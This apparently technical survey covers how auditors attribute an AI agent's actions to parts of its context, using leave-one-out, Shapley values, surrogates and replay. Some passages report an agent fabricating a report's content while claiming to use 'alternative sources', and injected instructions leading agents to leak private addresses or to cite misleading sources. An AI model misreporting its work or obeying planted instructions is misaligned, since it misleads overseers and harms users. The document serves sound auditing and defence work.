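An instruction can change an agent's action even when none of the instruction's words appear in the action. Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to resolve complaints generously, and the agent refunds $40 for order 4821093377. The amount and the order number match the shop's records, but nothing in the call matches the instruction. Without the instruction, the agent might only have apologised. Text matching can therefore show where the details of a tool call came from, but it often can't show why the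 agent chose that tool.

Prohibitions leave even less trace, because they work by preventing actions. Hou and colleagues mention an assistant that deleted business emails after its software shortened the context and removed an instruction not to delete anything. Matching the deletion command against the remaining context would not reveal the missing instruction. An auditor would have to compare the original and shortened contexts, then restore the instruction and see whether the agent still deleted the emails.

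### Asking the model

An agent can usually give a plausible reason for what it did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* tests whether such reasons are accurate. The researchers measure how often removing each component of a prompt changes the model's answer, then ask the model which removal would change it most.

In the jigsaw puzzle described earlier, the requirement to convert units mattered most, and the instruction to give a smaller number made no difference. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the instruction as the most important, reasoning that an explicit request for a smaller number would make its answer lower than the calculated one. But none of its five original answers followed that request.

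A misleading statement changed the answers that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to an arithmetic problem. When asked about the statement separately, both models wrongly predicted that they would disregard it.

Six commercial models, including these three, scored an average of 0.81 at naming the most influential component. Ties raise this score, because the researchers accept any component that ties for the largest effect. If no removal changes the answer, all three components tie and every choice is correct. The researchers therefore also report skill, the model's score minus the score for always naming the same option. They trained three open models on this task with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the measured effects.

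| Model | Skill before training | Skill after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.030 | +0.074 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | +0.137 |

Before training, the models did little or no better than always giving the same answer. Training helped two of them, but the best result was only 14 percentage points above that baseline. Some of the gain may not reflect better self-knowledge. GPT-OSS improved just as much on this task after training to predict how often some feature, such as a safety warning, would appear in its responses. When the researchers trained it on all their tasks together, they attributed only 38 percent of its overall improvement to more accurate answers and the rest to more answers being in a valid format.

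Models may also have no special insight into their own behaviour. After training to predict how likely an edit was to change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But between Qwen and GPT-OSS, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. An agent's stated reason is therefore often closer to an informed guess from the prompt than to a record of what happened inside the model.

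Asking the model for its sources instead of its reasons has similar problems. In the AttnTrace experiments, only 22 percent of the passages that the Llama model cited contained the injected instructions, though 68 percent were correct in the test with false documents. An attacker can also plant a passage that causes a harmful action and tells the model to cite something else as its source.

The answer can still help an auditor decide what to test. If an agent says it issued a refund because the order was late and shop policy allows refunds for late orders, it has cited the rule but not a particular document. This suggests removing D1 and D2 together. The researchers also recommend treating self-reports as advice to check against the model's behaviour. Checking one often takes only a few runs. In the puzzle, five runs without the instruction showed that Opus 4.7's explanation was wrong.

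## When an attribution can be trusted

Most attribution scores are harder to check than a model's stated reason, and they can mislead for four different reasons:

- The analyst tested too few masks, so another random draw would have given different scores.
- The model's output varies from run to run, and the analyst mistook this variation for an effect.
- The surrogate fits the action score badly.
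- The question has no unique answer, so better measurements can't settle it.

The right fix depends on why the scores are unreliable. For example, testing more masks makes them more precise, but it won't help if the surrogate can't represent interactions between parts of the context.

### Too few runs

Leave-one-out involves no random choice of masks, so if the analyst computes probabilities, its scores have no sampling error. Methods that draw masks at random do. The most direct check is to repeat the whole analysis with new masks. Francom and Nachtsheim did this 20 times for each number of runs when they compared methods. Engineers more often use the bootstrap, which needs no new runs:

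1. From the N recorded runs, draw N at random, allowing repeats. For Morris screening, draw whole rounds instead.
2. Recompute every score from this resample.
3. Do this about 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of a component's recomputed scores is its confidence interval.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models* (Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener, 2016) uses the bootstrap to define three kinds of convergence. The values have converged when the widest confidence interval is narrower than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking has converged when important inputs move by less than one place, on average, between almost any two resamples. Screening has converged when every low-scoring input has an interval narrower than 0.05. The table shows how many runs each kind took for two models of river flow.

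| Model and method | Screening | Ranking | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 parameters, Morris | 560 | 7,000 | 560,000 |
| 13 parameters, total effects | 262,500 | 112,500 | 450,000 |
| 50 parameters, Morris | 5,100 | 4,590 | more than 102,000 |
| 50 parameters, total effects | 208,000 | 130,000 | more than 520,000 |

Estimating exact values takes the most runs because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. In the refund example, ten rounds of Morris screening give each average effect a standard error of 0.12, which is usually enough to rank the tool output T, at 0.64, above the policy documents, at 0.21. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 1,350 rounds. Morris screening can be quick because an input that never matters has an effect near zero in every round.

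The number of runs needed for a ranking depends on how far apart the scores are. With the Morris method, the 50-parameter model needed fewer runs than the 13-parameter one because three of its parameters clearly stood out. Two identical documents would never settle into a stable order, so the analyst should report them as tied. Sarrazin and colleagues found no rule for choosing the number of runs in advance. The rankings for both models were still far from stable after the ten rounds that a standard guide suggests.

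The bootstrap can also give false confidence, because it can't reveal an effect that is missing from the recorded runs. For example, when five documents state the refund rule, ten rounds of Morris screening will usually miss the effect of any given one. All ten of that document's measured effects are then zero, so every resample gives zero and the confidence interval has no width. Sarrazin and colleagues saw a milder form of this, in which some intervals widened as they added runs before narrowing again.

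They therefore tested the inputs they had screened out by holding them at 20 different combinations of values, varying the rest, and checking whether the distribution of outputs changed. For the 50-parameter model, the usual practice of ignoring inputs with a total effect below 0.01 would have discarded some that mattered. An analyst can test a context the same way by running a set of masks twice, once with all the discarded components present and once with all removed. If the discarded components include the five documents, the refund probability will fall sharply in the second set.

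The accuracy of a score also depends on the formula used to estimate it. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight formulas for the total effect on thousands of artificial functions with 3 to 100 inputs. For the best four, the median correlation between the estimated and true rankings was about 0.9. For the other four, it was between 0.2 and 0.35, and these formulas sometimes reversed the true order.

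One of the best formulas, by Jansen, averages the squared change in the action score when the analyst redraws one component's state, then divides by twice the score's variance. If the component never affects the score, every change is zero, so the estimate is exactly zero after any number of runs. The weaker formulas multiply pairs of scores and subtract large, nearly equal quantities, which leaves noise and can give negative shares of the variance. Sarrazin and colleagues used a weaker formula, which may partly explain why their estimates of total effects needed so many runs.

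### Variation in the model's output

A hosted model can respond differently to the same context even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. The main reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, because rounding would remove each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010.

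A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can affect which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. A provider may also update the model or its software during an experiment.

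Sampling at temperature zero hides any effect that doesn't change the most probable action, so an analyst who can't see the probabilities learns more by sampling at the agent's normal temperature.

Sampling has its own error. If the agent issues refunds at rates p₁ and p₂ in two contexts, and the analyst samples each context n times, the standard error of the difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

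When two contexts both produce an action at a rate near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the rates is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of samples of each context. A standard error of 0.05 therefore takes 200 samples of each, and the 95 percent confidence interval still extends about 10 percentage points either way. At that sample size, leave-one-out with 20 components takes 21 × 200 = 4,200 runs. Measuring an interaction between two components means comparing four rates, so the same precision takes 400 samples of each context, or 1,600 runs per pair. Large effects are much easier to detect. Ten samples of each context are enough to distinguish a refund rate of 0.90 from one of 0.05.

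Random masks use noisy samples more efficiently than leave-one-out. Suppose the analyst draws 400 masks and samples one action for each. About 200 masks keep any given component and about 200 remove it, so the difference in refund rate between the two groups has a standard error of at most about 0.05. The analyst can use the same 400 runs for all 20 components, while leave-one-out needs more than ten times as many. However, this difference estimates a component's average effect over many masks, not the effect of removing it from the full context.

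Testing many components also produces false alarms. If none of 20 components has an effect, one of them, on average, will have a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero. The analyst can guard against this by retesting the highest-scoring components with new samples. Running the unaltered context at intervals throughout the experiment also helps reveal whether the provider changed the model during that time.

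### A surrogate that fits badly

Faithfulness is how well an attribution predicts what the model does under new perturbations. Butler and colleagues measure it in two ways. One is the share of variance that the surrogate explains:

R² = 1 − Σ [f(v) − f̂(v)]² / Σ [f(v) − f̄]²,

where f̂ is the surrogate's prediction, f̄ is the average action score, and the sums run over masks. They estimated R² from 1,000 test masks for each input. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. It can also be negative.

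R² measures how accurately a surrogate predicts results over the masks in the test, so it favours scores designed to minimise that prediction error. With uniformly drawn masks, the best additive surrogate for the refund uses the Banzhaf values and has an R² of 0.73. A surrogate that starts from the empty context and adds the exact Shapley values has an R² of 0.64, because Shapley values aren't designed to minimise this error. Butler and colleagues left SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods, out of their comparison partly because earlier tests had given it an R² below zero. That result is a good reason not to use SHAP for predicting new masks, but it doesn't show that SHAP estimates Shapley values badly.

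A low R² can also come from noisy measurements. If the analyst samples one action per mask instead of computing the refund probability, even a surrogate that outputs every true probability reaches an R² of only 0.73, because it can't predict which action each sample will produce. The best additive surrogate happens to reach the same R² with exact probabilities, but there the cause is misfit. The analyst can distinguish noise from misfit by sampling each test mask several times and averaging the results, which reduces only the noise.

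Tracking R² on unseen masks as the number of fitting masks grows also helps. If R² is still rising, the surrogate needs more runs. If it levels off well below 1 and the measurements aren't noisy, the surrogate has the wrong form, as when an additive surrogate reaches its limit. But a more flexible surrogate isn't always better. In tests by Butler and colleagues, SPEX, which includes interactions, was competitive with an additive surrogate only when it had many masks.

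A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss an important cause. In the example with five copies of the refund rule, a surrogate that leaves out all five still explains 94 percent of the variance.

The other test removes the r components that the surrogate expects to matter most and measures the relative change:

Δ(r) = |f(full context) − f(context without them)| / |f(full context)|.

For the refund, removing T gives (0.90 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.94. Any method that ranks T first gets this result, whatever scores it gives the policy documents. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding one way to stop the action, without giving a complete account of its causes. It can also do well by picking text whose removal merely disrupts the context, which is the off-distribution problem again. The division makes sense for probabilities but not for logits, because a probability of 0.5 has a logit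 of zero, which would make the denominator zero.

Whether the test distinguishes between methods can depend on r. Suppose the analyst keeps T fixed, leaving D1, D2 and a page of opening hours as the removable components. With r = 1, every method gets zero on the test. With r = 2, a method that gives both documents positive scores removes them and gets 0.94. Leave-one-out gives all three components a score of zero, so it might remove the opening hours and one document, and get zero on the test.

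### Questions with no unique answer

Some problems would remain even with unlimited runs and a perfect surrogate. Several theorems set limits on attribution, but they apply only partly to experiments where the analyst controls the masks.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for attribution methods that are complete and linear, no test based only on the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds when a feature changes slightly. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some comparison inputs. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input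 and the actual one.

Suppose, for example, that an agent's refund probability depends only on the price of the order, which is $100. Completeness then requires the price's score to equal the refund probability at $100 minus the average refund probability over all prices. If the developer changes the refund probability for $500 orders, the average changes and so does the score, even though the agent treats orders of $99, $100 and $101 as before. So the score can't be used to tell whether a slightly higher price would make a refund more likely.

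The proof needs three conditions:

- The feature can take more than a few values.
- The comparison inputs include values outside the range the question is about.
- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the actual value with different behaviour further away.

The guarantee also has to hold for every model in the class, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful scores for typical models. But Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained neural networks on eight datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images.

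Masks don't meet the first condition, because a component is either present or absent. With only one component, a complete score is exactly the effect of removing it. With several, Shapley values can still mislead, because they average a component's effects and opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the refund probability is 0.50 with neither of two notes, 0.10 with note A alone, 0.50 with note B alone and 0.90 with both. Note A lowers the probability by 0.40 when B is missing and raises it by 0.40 when B is present, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet removing A from the full context cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.50. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

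Their advice is to define the question first and then answer it by evaluating the model repeatedly, which suits an auditor well. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores alone, but an analyst who wants to know whether the refund needed note A can remove the note and rerun the agent. For a question about a price, where the theorem's conditions may well hold, the analyst can rerun the agent with the prices of interest.

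*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups can avoid this. This limit is closer to the problem of duplicate documents. In the refund example, treating D1 and D2 as one component similarly removes the redundancy between them, but not their interaction with T.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when developers retrain a model. They prove that no ranking of features can meet all three of these requirements:

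- It is faithful, meaning that it puts the feature a model relies on more above the one it relies on less.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every retrained model.
- It decides every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes only that some retrained models rely more on one feature of a correlated pair and others rely more on the other. A stable ranking without ties must put the same feature first every time, so it is wrong about some of the models. The result matters because this assumption often holds in practice. The researchers retrained models 20 times on each of 77 public datasets. In 68 percent of the datasets, at least one correlated pair swapped places in more than a tenth of the models.

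This theorem doesn't limit an audit of one decision. The auditor is studying the model that issued the refund, so it doesn't matter that a retrained version might have relied on different text. Caraker and colleagues list a single fixed model as an exception. Correlation is also less of a problem, because the auditor can remove D1 and keep D2 even if the two always appear together in normal use. The theorem matters when the auditor wants a conclusion that will still hold after the provider's next update, or uses a stand-in for the model that acted.

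Caraker and colleagues also looked for this instability in DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained five times to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In 14.5 percent of pairs of neighbouring tokens, the two tokens' order of importance, as measured by attention, changed in more than a tenth of the models. They call this preliminary evidence, not an extension of the theorem.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits the information that complete and linear scores provide, but recent papers don't always describe it accurately. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity incompatible, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that methods must disagree.

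### Disagreement and small changes to the input

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Engineers have the same problem. *Sensitivity analysis for sets* (2023) compares sensitivity indices on an air pollution model, and two of them rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

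Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct if they measure different things. In the refund example, leave-one-out gives the documents no credit, while Shapley values give them some. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by more than their confidence intervals allow, the analyst should look for an error or a change in the model. Agreement can also be misleading, because using the same unnatural placeholder can bias both methods in the same way.

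Another test is whether an explanation stays the same after small changes to the input. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, used leave-one-out to find the most important word in news items and reviews. They then introduced typos, deleted or shuffled words, or paraphrased the text, and checked whether the most important word changed. They set the temperature to zero so that sampling noise would not affect the comparison.

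| | BERT and RoBERTa (average) | Four larger language models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 47% | 12.5% |
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |

The most stable model was Llama with 70 billion parameters, at 8.3 percent (95 percent bootstrap interval, 7 to 9 percent). This is encouraging for large models, but the measurement may be flawed. When words tie for the highest score, the researchers choose one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. If a model is so confident that removing any single word changes nothing, all the words tie, and the "most important" word will usually stay the same even though it matters no more than the others. This could easily happen in a long review that repeats the same opinion. The larger models were still more stable when the predicted label stayed the same, but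 this doesn't rule out ties.

An explanation can change after an edit and still be correct. If the edit deletes the word that decided the prediction, another word has to take its place in the explanation. Stability is therefore most informative for edits that shouldn't matter, such as swapping in a synonym or changing a heading. An auditor should check that the scores are clearly above zero before treating stability as a good sign.

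### What to report

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies to use in reporting the mathematical choices behind an attribution. They group these choices under five headings, which the table applies to a possible refund audit.

| Choice | Question | Possible answer for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does a component's absence mean? | Deletion, with each tool call removed together with its reply |
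| Reference | What is the comparison? | The system prompt and the customer's request alone |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count? | Masks that keep each component with probability one half |
| Path | Along what route does the method add up gradients? | None, because the audit doesn't use gradients |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | None, because the audit only observes outputs |

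These answers define the score. To show how precisely the analyst measured it, an audit should report the number of runs, the confidence intervals, the variation between runs of the unaltered context, and, if it uses a surrogate, R² on unseen masks. Ideally, the analyst would also publish the masks and the measured action scores, so that other people could refit the surrogate or estimate a different kind of score without running the model again.

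## Tracing an action back through many steps

An agent may act on something it read many steps earlier. Suppose the support agent reads the refund policy at the start of a conversation, writes "delayed orders qualify for a refund" in its notes, and issues the refund ten steps later. If an analyst deletes the policy from the final context but leaves the note, the refund will probably be as likely as before. This is the redundancy problem again, except that the agent wrote the second copy itself and would not have written it without the first.

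### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a component is the change in the action's probability when the analyst alters that component and keeps all the later text as recorded. The total effect also includes whatever the alteration would have changed in the later text. Let c be the component as the agent read it, c′ its replacement (or nothing, for a deletion), m the recorded text that came after it, and a the action. Then

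direct effect = p(a | c, m) − p(a | c′, m)

total effect = E[p(a | c, M)] − E[p(a | c′, M′)],

where M and M′ are the later text that the agent and its tools produce when the run continues from c and from c′, and E is the average over many such runs. Leave-one-out and other methods that mask parts of the final context measure direct effects. To measure a total effect, the analyst has to go back to the step where the component appeared, change it and let the agent continue. The new runs will take different routes, so the analyst also needs a rule for which actions count as the same, such as any refund to this customer.

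In the table, D1 is the shop's only policy document, and the tool output T stays in place. The agent copies the refund rule into its note if and only if it reads D1.

| Document D1 | Agent's note | Refund probability |
|---|---|---|
| kept | contains the rule | 0.90 |
| deleted | contains the rule | 0.90 |
| kept | lacks the rule | 0.90 |
| deleted | lacks the rule | 0.05 |

The direct effect of D1, which compares the first two rows, is zero. The total effect, which compares the first row with the last, is 0.85. The effect through the note doesn't explain the difference, because it is also zero. The third row shows that nothing changes when the analyst keeps D1 but swaps in the note that the agent would have written without it. Blocking either route alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so an analyst who tests the routes one at a time can miss the total effect. Mahale's toy agent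 had the opposite pattern, with a direct effect of 0.25 and a total effect of zero.

A shop deciding whether to withdraw D1 needs to know its total effect, while an engineer building a filter that removes suspicious text just before each refund needs the direct effect, because by then the agent has already written its notes. If the agent has also shortened its history by that point, D1 may no longer be in the final context, in which case masking parts of that context can't test its effect.

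Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, use a direct test of whether an agent erred because its software had dropped, garbled or buried some information. They hold the earlier steps fixed, edit the context at one decision, and sample the next action several times with and without the edit. They argue that rerunning the whole task would cost more, and that the later steps might diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. However, their test doesn't show whether the task would have ended differently.

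### Revealing the trajectory one component at a time

Qian and colleagues avoid the problem of later copies without running the agent again. They show the model the start of the trajectory, add one component at a time, and measure how likely the recorded action is at each point:

ψ_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i)

g_i = ψ_i − ψ_{i−1}.

The gain g_i is the attribution score of component C_i. In the example with the note, D1 scores 2.89 because it is scored before the note enters the context, and the note then adds nothing. Leave-one-out would give both zero. The method also needs little computation, because each shortened context is a prefix of the full one and caching works well.

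Incremental scores depend on the order in which the agent reads things, because all the credit goes to the component that completes the set the agent needs. In the original refund example, with two policy documents, D1 scores 2.89 and the others zero if the agent reads T, D1 and D2 in that order. If it reads D1 before T, the 2.89 goes to T instead. Shapley values average over every order, while incremental scoring uses only the one that occurred. Using the actual order has some merit, since it is a fact about the run and the agent did learn of the delay before it read the policy. But if the agent requests several documents at once, their order in the context may reflect only which search finished first. And when T comes first, a reader could wrongly conclude from its score of zero that the delay had no influence on the refund.

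Another limitation is that ψ_i measures how likely the agent is to take the action immediately. An agent that has read only the customer's demand for a refund will probably look up the order first, so the probability of an immediate refund call is low even if the agent is likely to issue one eventually. Components that start a long chain of steps can therefore get low scores.

The details of a tool call can also add more to T's score than the decision to make the call. A ten-digit order number that first appears in T can add up to 23, about eight times the 2.89 that the refund decision adds. An analyst can avoid this by scoring only the choice of tool.

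Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories from an agent running on Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote seven of the tasks themselves and took the library search from a public benchmark.

| Task | What the agent did | Component with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Spending advice | recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | the user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
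| Parcel delivery | moved the delivery from the front door to the garage | the memory lookup after the user reported a rainstorm |
| Fitness coaching | suggested gentle exercises | the agent's own earlier reply about a knee injury |
| Reading an email | sent private address data to an outsider | the email, which contained a planted instruction |
| Questions about a memo | answered correctly | the user's questions |
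| Library search | gave a wrong answer, "Belarus" | the first search results |
| Training manual | invented content for a report it couldn't find | the user's request, which described the report |
| Adding up costs | calculated the right total | the file with the prices |

These answers are plausible, and the one for the training manual is revealing because the agent claimed to have used "alternative sources", while the scores pointed to the user's own description of the report. In the fitness case, the top component was a reply where the agent restated an injury the user had mentioned one step earlier. An auditor would want to go further back, and could do so by repeating the analysis with that reply as the action.

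The only numerical test covers sentences within the components the method had already selected. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The sum of the drop and hold scores ranked one of these first 94 percent of the time (a measure called Hit@1), compared with 81 percent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. All three figures are multiples of one sixteenth, after rounding, which suggests that there were 16 components and that the summed score's lead comes from two of them. The test doesn't cover the incremental scores, and because the annotators judged by reading, it measures whether a method finds the sentences that look most relevant.

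### Replaying from an earlier step

To find out what the agent would have gone on to do, the analyst has to let it run. *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool from June 2026, restores the agent's recorded state at a chosen step, makes one of five changes, and lets the agent continue many times:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model
- force a different action
- replace a tool's output
- edit the earlier history
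- switch to another model from that step onwards.

Replacing a tool's output or editing the history measures the total effect of a piece of context. To find the step responsible for a bad outcome, however, the attribution tool resamples the agent's actions without changing the context. This shows only how much the outcome depended on chance at that step.

Resampling one action is complicated because the agent must also redo every later step. Suppose that in the recorded run, an agent looks up an order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. Given what it has read, it decides on a refund 30 percent of the time, and it always carries out its decision.

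| First step drawn again | Share of new runs with a refund | Fall from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Decide to refund | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Call the refund tool | 1.00 | 0 |

The lookup appears as important as the decision only because redoing the lookup also redoes the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here the rule selects the decision, after which the refund was certain.

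The step the rule selects can change with the number of runs. If the agent carried out its decision only 90 percent of the time, the final call would have an effect of 0.10. With 10 runs, a bootstrap interval for that effect would almost always include zero, so the rule would select the decision. With 100 runs, the interval would almost always exclude zero, so the rule would select the final call. An analyst can prevent this by fixing a minimum effect size in advance.

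A more serious limitation is that resampling actions finds nothing when the outcome doesn't depend on chance. If a planted instruction makes the agent issue a refund every time, resampling shows no effect at any step, even though the instruction caused the refund. To detect that effect, the analyst has to replace the tool output that contained the instruction.

When two mistakes jointly cause a failure, the commitment rule selects only the later one. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore also estimates Shapley values, for steps rather than components. It holds some steps at their recorded actions, resamples the others, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. The developer tested this on an artificial three-step process with a known answer, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong. The published total of 0.91 implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30 percent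 of the time when resampled, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The two steps play symmetric roles, so the correct value for each is half the total, or 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for the third step. Single-step effects would be 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which add up to far more than the total.

This test shows that the estimator does its arithmetic correctly, but not how well the method works on a language model with real tools, and the demonstrations used simulated ones. Replay is harder outside a simulation. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks replay as the strongest evidence about which events in a trajectory mattered, above tracing the flow of information, but points out that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services can prevent a faithful restart. For example, if the original refund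 has already reached the customer's bank, the shop's system might reject a second one.

### Finding the step where a run failed

Most research on long trajectories addresses the narrower question of which step made a task fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined this problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures in multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and also correcting the steps that follow, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. Taken literally, this definition could make a harmless early error decisive, because the later corrections would be enough for the task to succeed.

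Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. In 2025, the best method found the labelled step only 14 percent of the time. Later systems have reached 52 percent on the part of the dataset with automatically designed teams of agents, and 28 percent on the rest.

Such figures mean little without knowing how well a method could do by ignoring the content. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents in a simulated airline and shop. In three of their five sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, better than any method they tested. Most of these agents had given up while the task was still possible, and the labelling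 convention put the error at the point where they stopped. When the researchers checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 (11 percent) contained a step that had made success impossible.

The agents involved can also serve as judges. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had each agent review a failed session and vote on which part of the system was at fault. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, independent votes identified the part labelled as at fault more often than a single language model did. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to agree, often on the wrong part.

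### Placebo replays

Replay can replace the labels, but only with a control in which nothing is changed, because an agent may do better or worse on a second attempt by chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks and repeated each one three times with the same settings and a temperature of zero. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed. An analyst who had deleted a document before those reruns might easily have blamed the deletion for the failures.

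Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore give every replay a placebo. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's own original action. The score is

repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

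Running the placebo at one step is the same experiment as resampling the agent's actions from the next step onwards. *Causal Agent Replay* measures a step's importance with this experiment, while Canale and Soulis subtract its result.

The researchers built a simulated back office for an online retailer so that they could restore every state exactly and check the outcome without a judge. They used it to collect 62 failures that the agents repeated on most fresh attempts. They told the models that diagnosed these failures that the run had failed, but not why. These models couldn't pass advice to the agent, because the researchers discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement action.

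The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points (95 percent interval, 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32. No difference between models remained significant after correction for the 78 comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. The placebo, replaying the original action at a random step, led to success 28 percent of the time, but replays from the agent's first irreversible action had succeeded only 3.5 percent of the time. A placebo at one step therefore can't substitute for a placebo at another.

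One failed run shows how sensitive the results are to the exact step. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its final email was missing or incomplete.

| Correction | Models that proposed it | Successes after the correction | Successes after the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 | 1 to 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
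| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Corrections at steps 34 and 43 both helped, so a benchmark that accepted only one of these steps would have marked a useful diagnosis as wrong. Canale and Soulis therefore say that an effective intervention is not the same as a root cause. For example, an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40 can be corrected at either step. Canale and Soulis also ranked models by how well they agreed with the step that the other models chose most often, but this ranking correlated only 0.43 with the ranking by repair.

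They also tested whether models could prevent failures as they happened. As supervisors, the models watched the same 62 runs, mixed with successful ones, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved a repair of 45 points after the fact but only 31 live. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between them.

An auditor can use the same control for a document. Suppose the recorded run ended in a refund, and the auditor starts new runs from the point where the agent retrieved D1. If 60 percent of them end in a refund with D1 unchanged and 50 percent with D1 deleted, D1's total effect is 0.10. Comparing the runs without D1 to the recorded run alone would give 0.50. Five runs of each kind are too few for a single audit. If three of ten runs succeed and the correction makes no difference, all three successes will be corrected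 runs one time in twelve.

### A benchmark of 1,351 trajectories

Chen and colleagues compared incremental scoring with leave-one-out on a much larger scale in August 2026. In their benchmark, agents complete the user's task, take unsafe actions (often because of planted instructions) or refuse unsafe requests. Each trajectory has one component labelled as the primary cause. The table shows how often each method ranked that component first in the 1,349 trajectories the researchers scored. The rows that separate near from distant causes across all actions combine the researchers' published figures.

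| Action | Position of the labelled cause | Trajectories | Incremental scoring | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task | directly before the action | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| User's task | further back | 292 | 47% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | directly before the action | 189 | 41% | 85% |
| Unsafe action | further back | 342 | 30% | 37% |
| Refusal | directly before the action | 205 | 18% | 95% |
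| Refusal | further back | 204 | 13% | 45% |
| All | directly before the action | 511 | 45% | 92% |
| All | further back | 838 | 32% | 30% |
| All | anywhere | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Leave-one-out did better overall, but only because it did better on causes directly before the action. When the cause was further back, the two methods were about equal. For actions that served the user's task, incremental scoring did better, with 62 percent to leave-one-out's 37 percent. We would expect this if leave-one-out measures direct effects. By the time the agent acts, its earlier calls and their results already reflect the user's request, so deleting the request changes little. Incremental scoring tests the request before any of that text exists.

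Some unsafe trajectories also have labels for the intermediate steps. Leave-one-out was better at finding the steps through which the agent carried out the unsafe action. For two of the three sources of trajectories, incremental scoring was better at finding the earlier steps through which the attacker's influence spread.

Naagarajan and Streif's check is useful here too. A rule that always named the component directly before the action would be right in 511 of the 1,349 cases, or 38 percent. Incremental scoring was right in 37 percent of cases overall and 15 percent of refusals, compared with 50 percent of refusals for the rule. Leave-one-out beat the rule for every type of action. The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because those trajectories typically had only two candidates, the system prompt and the user's instruction.

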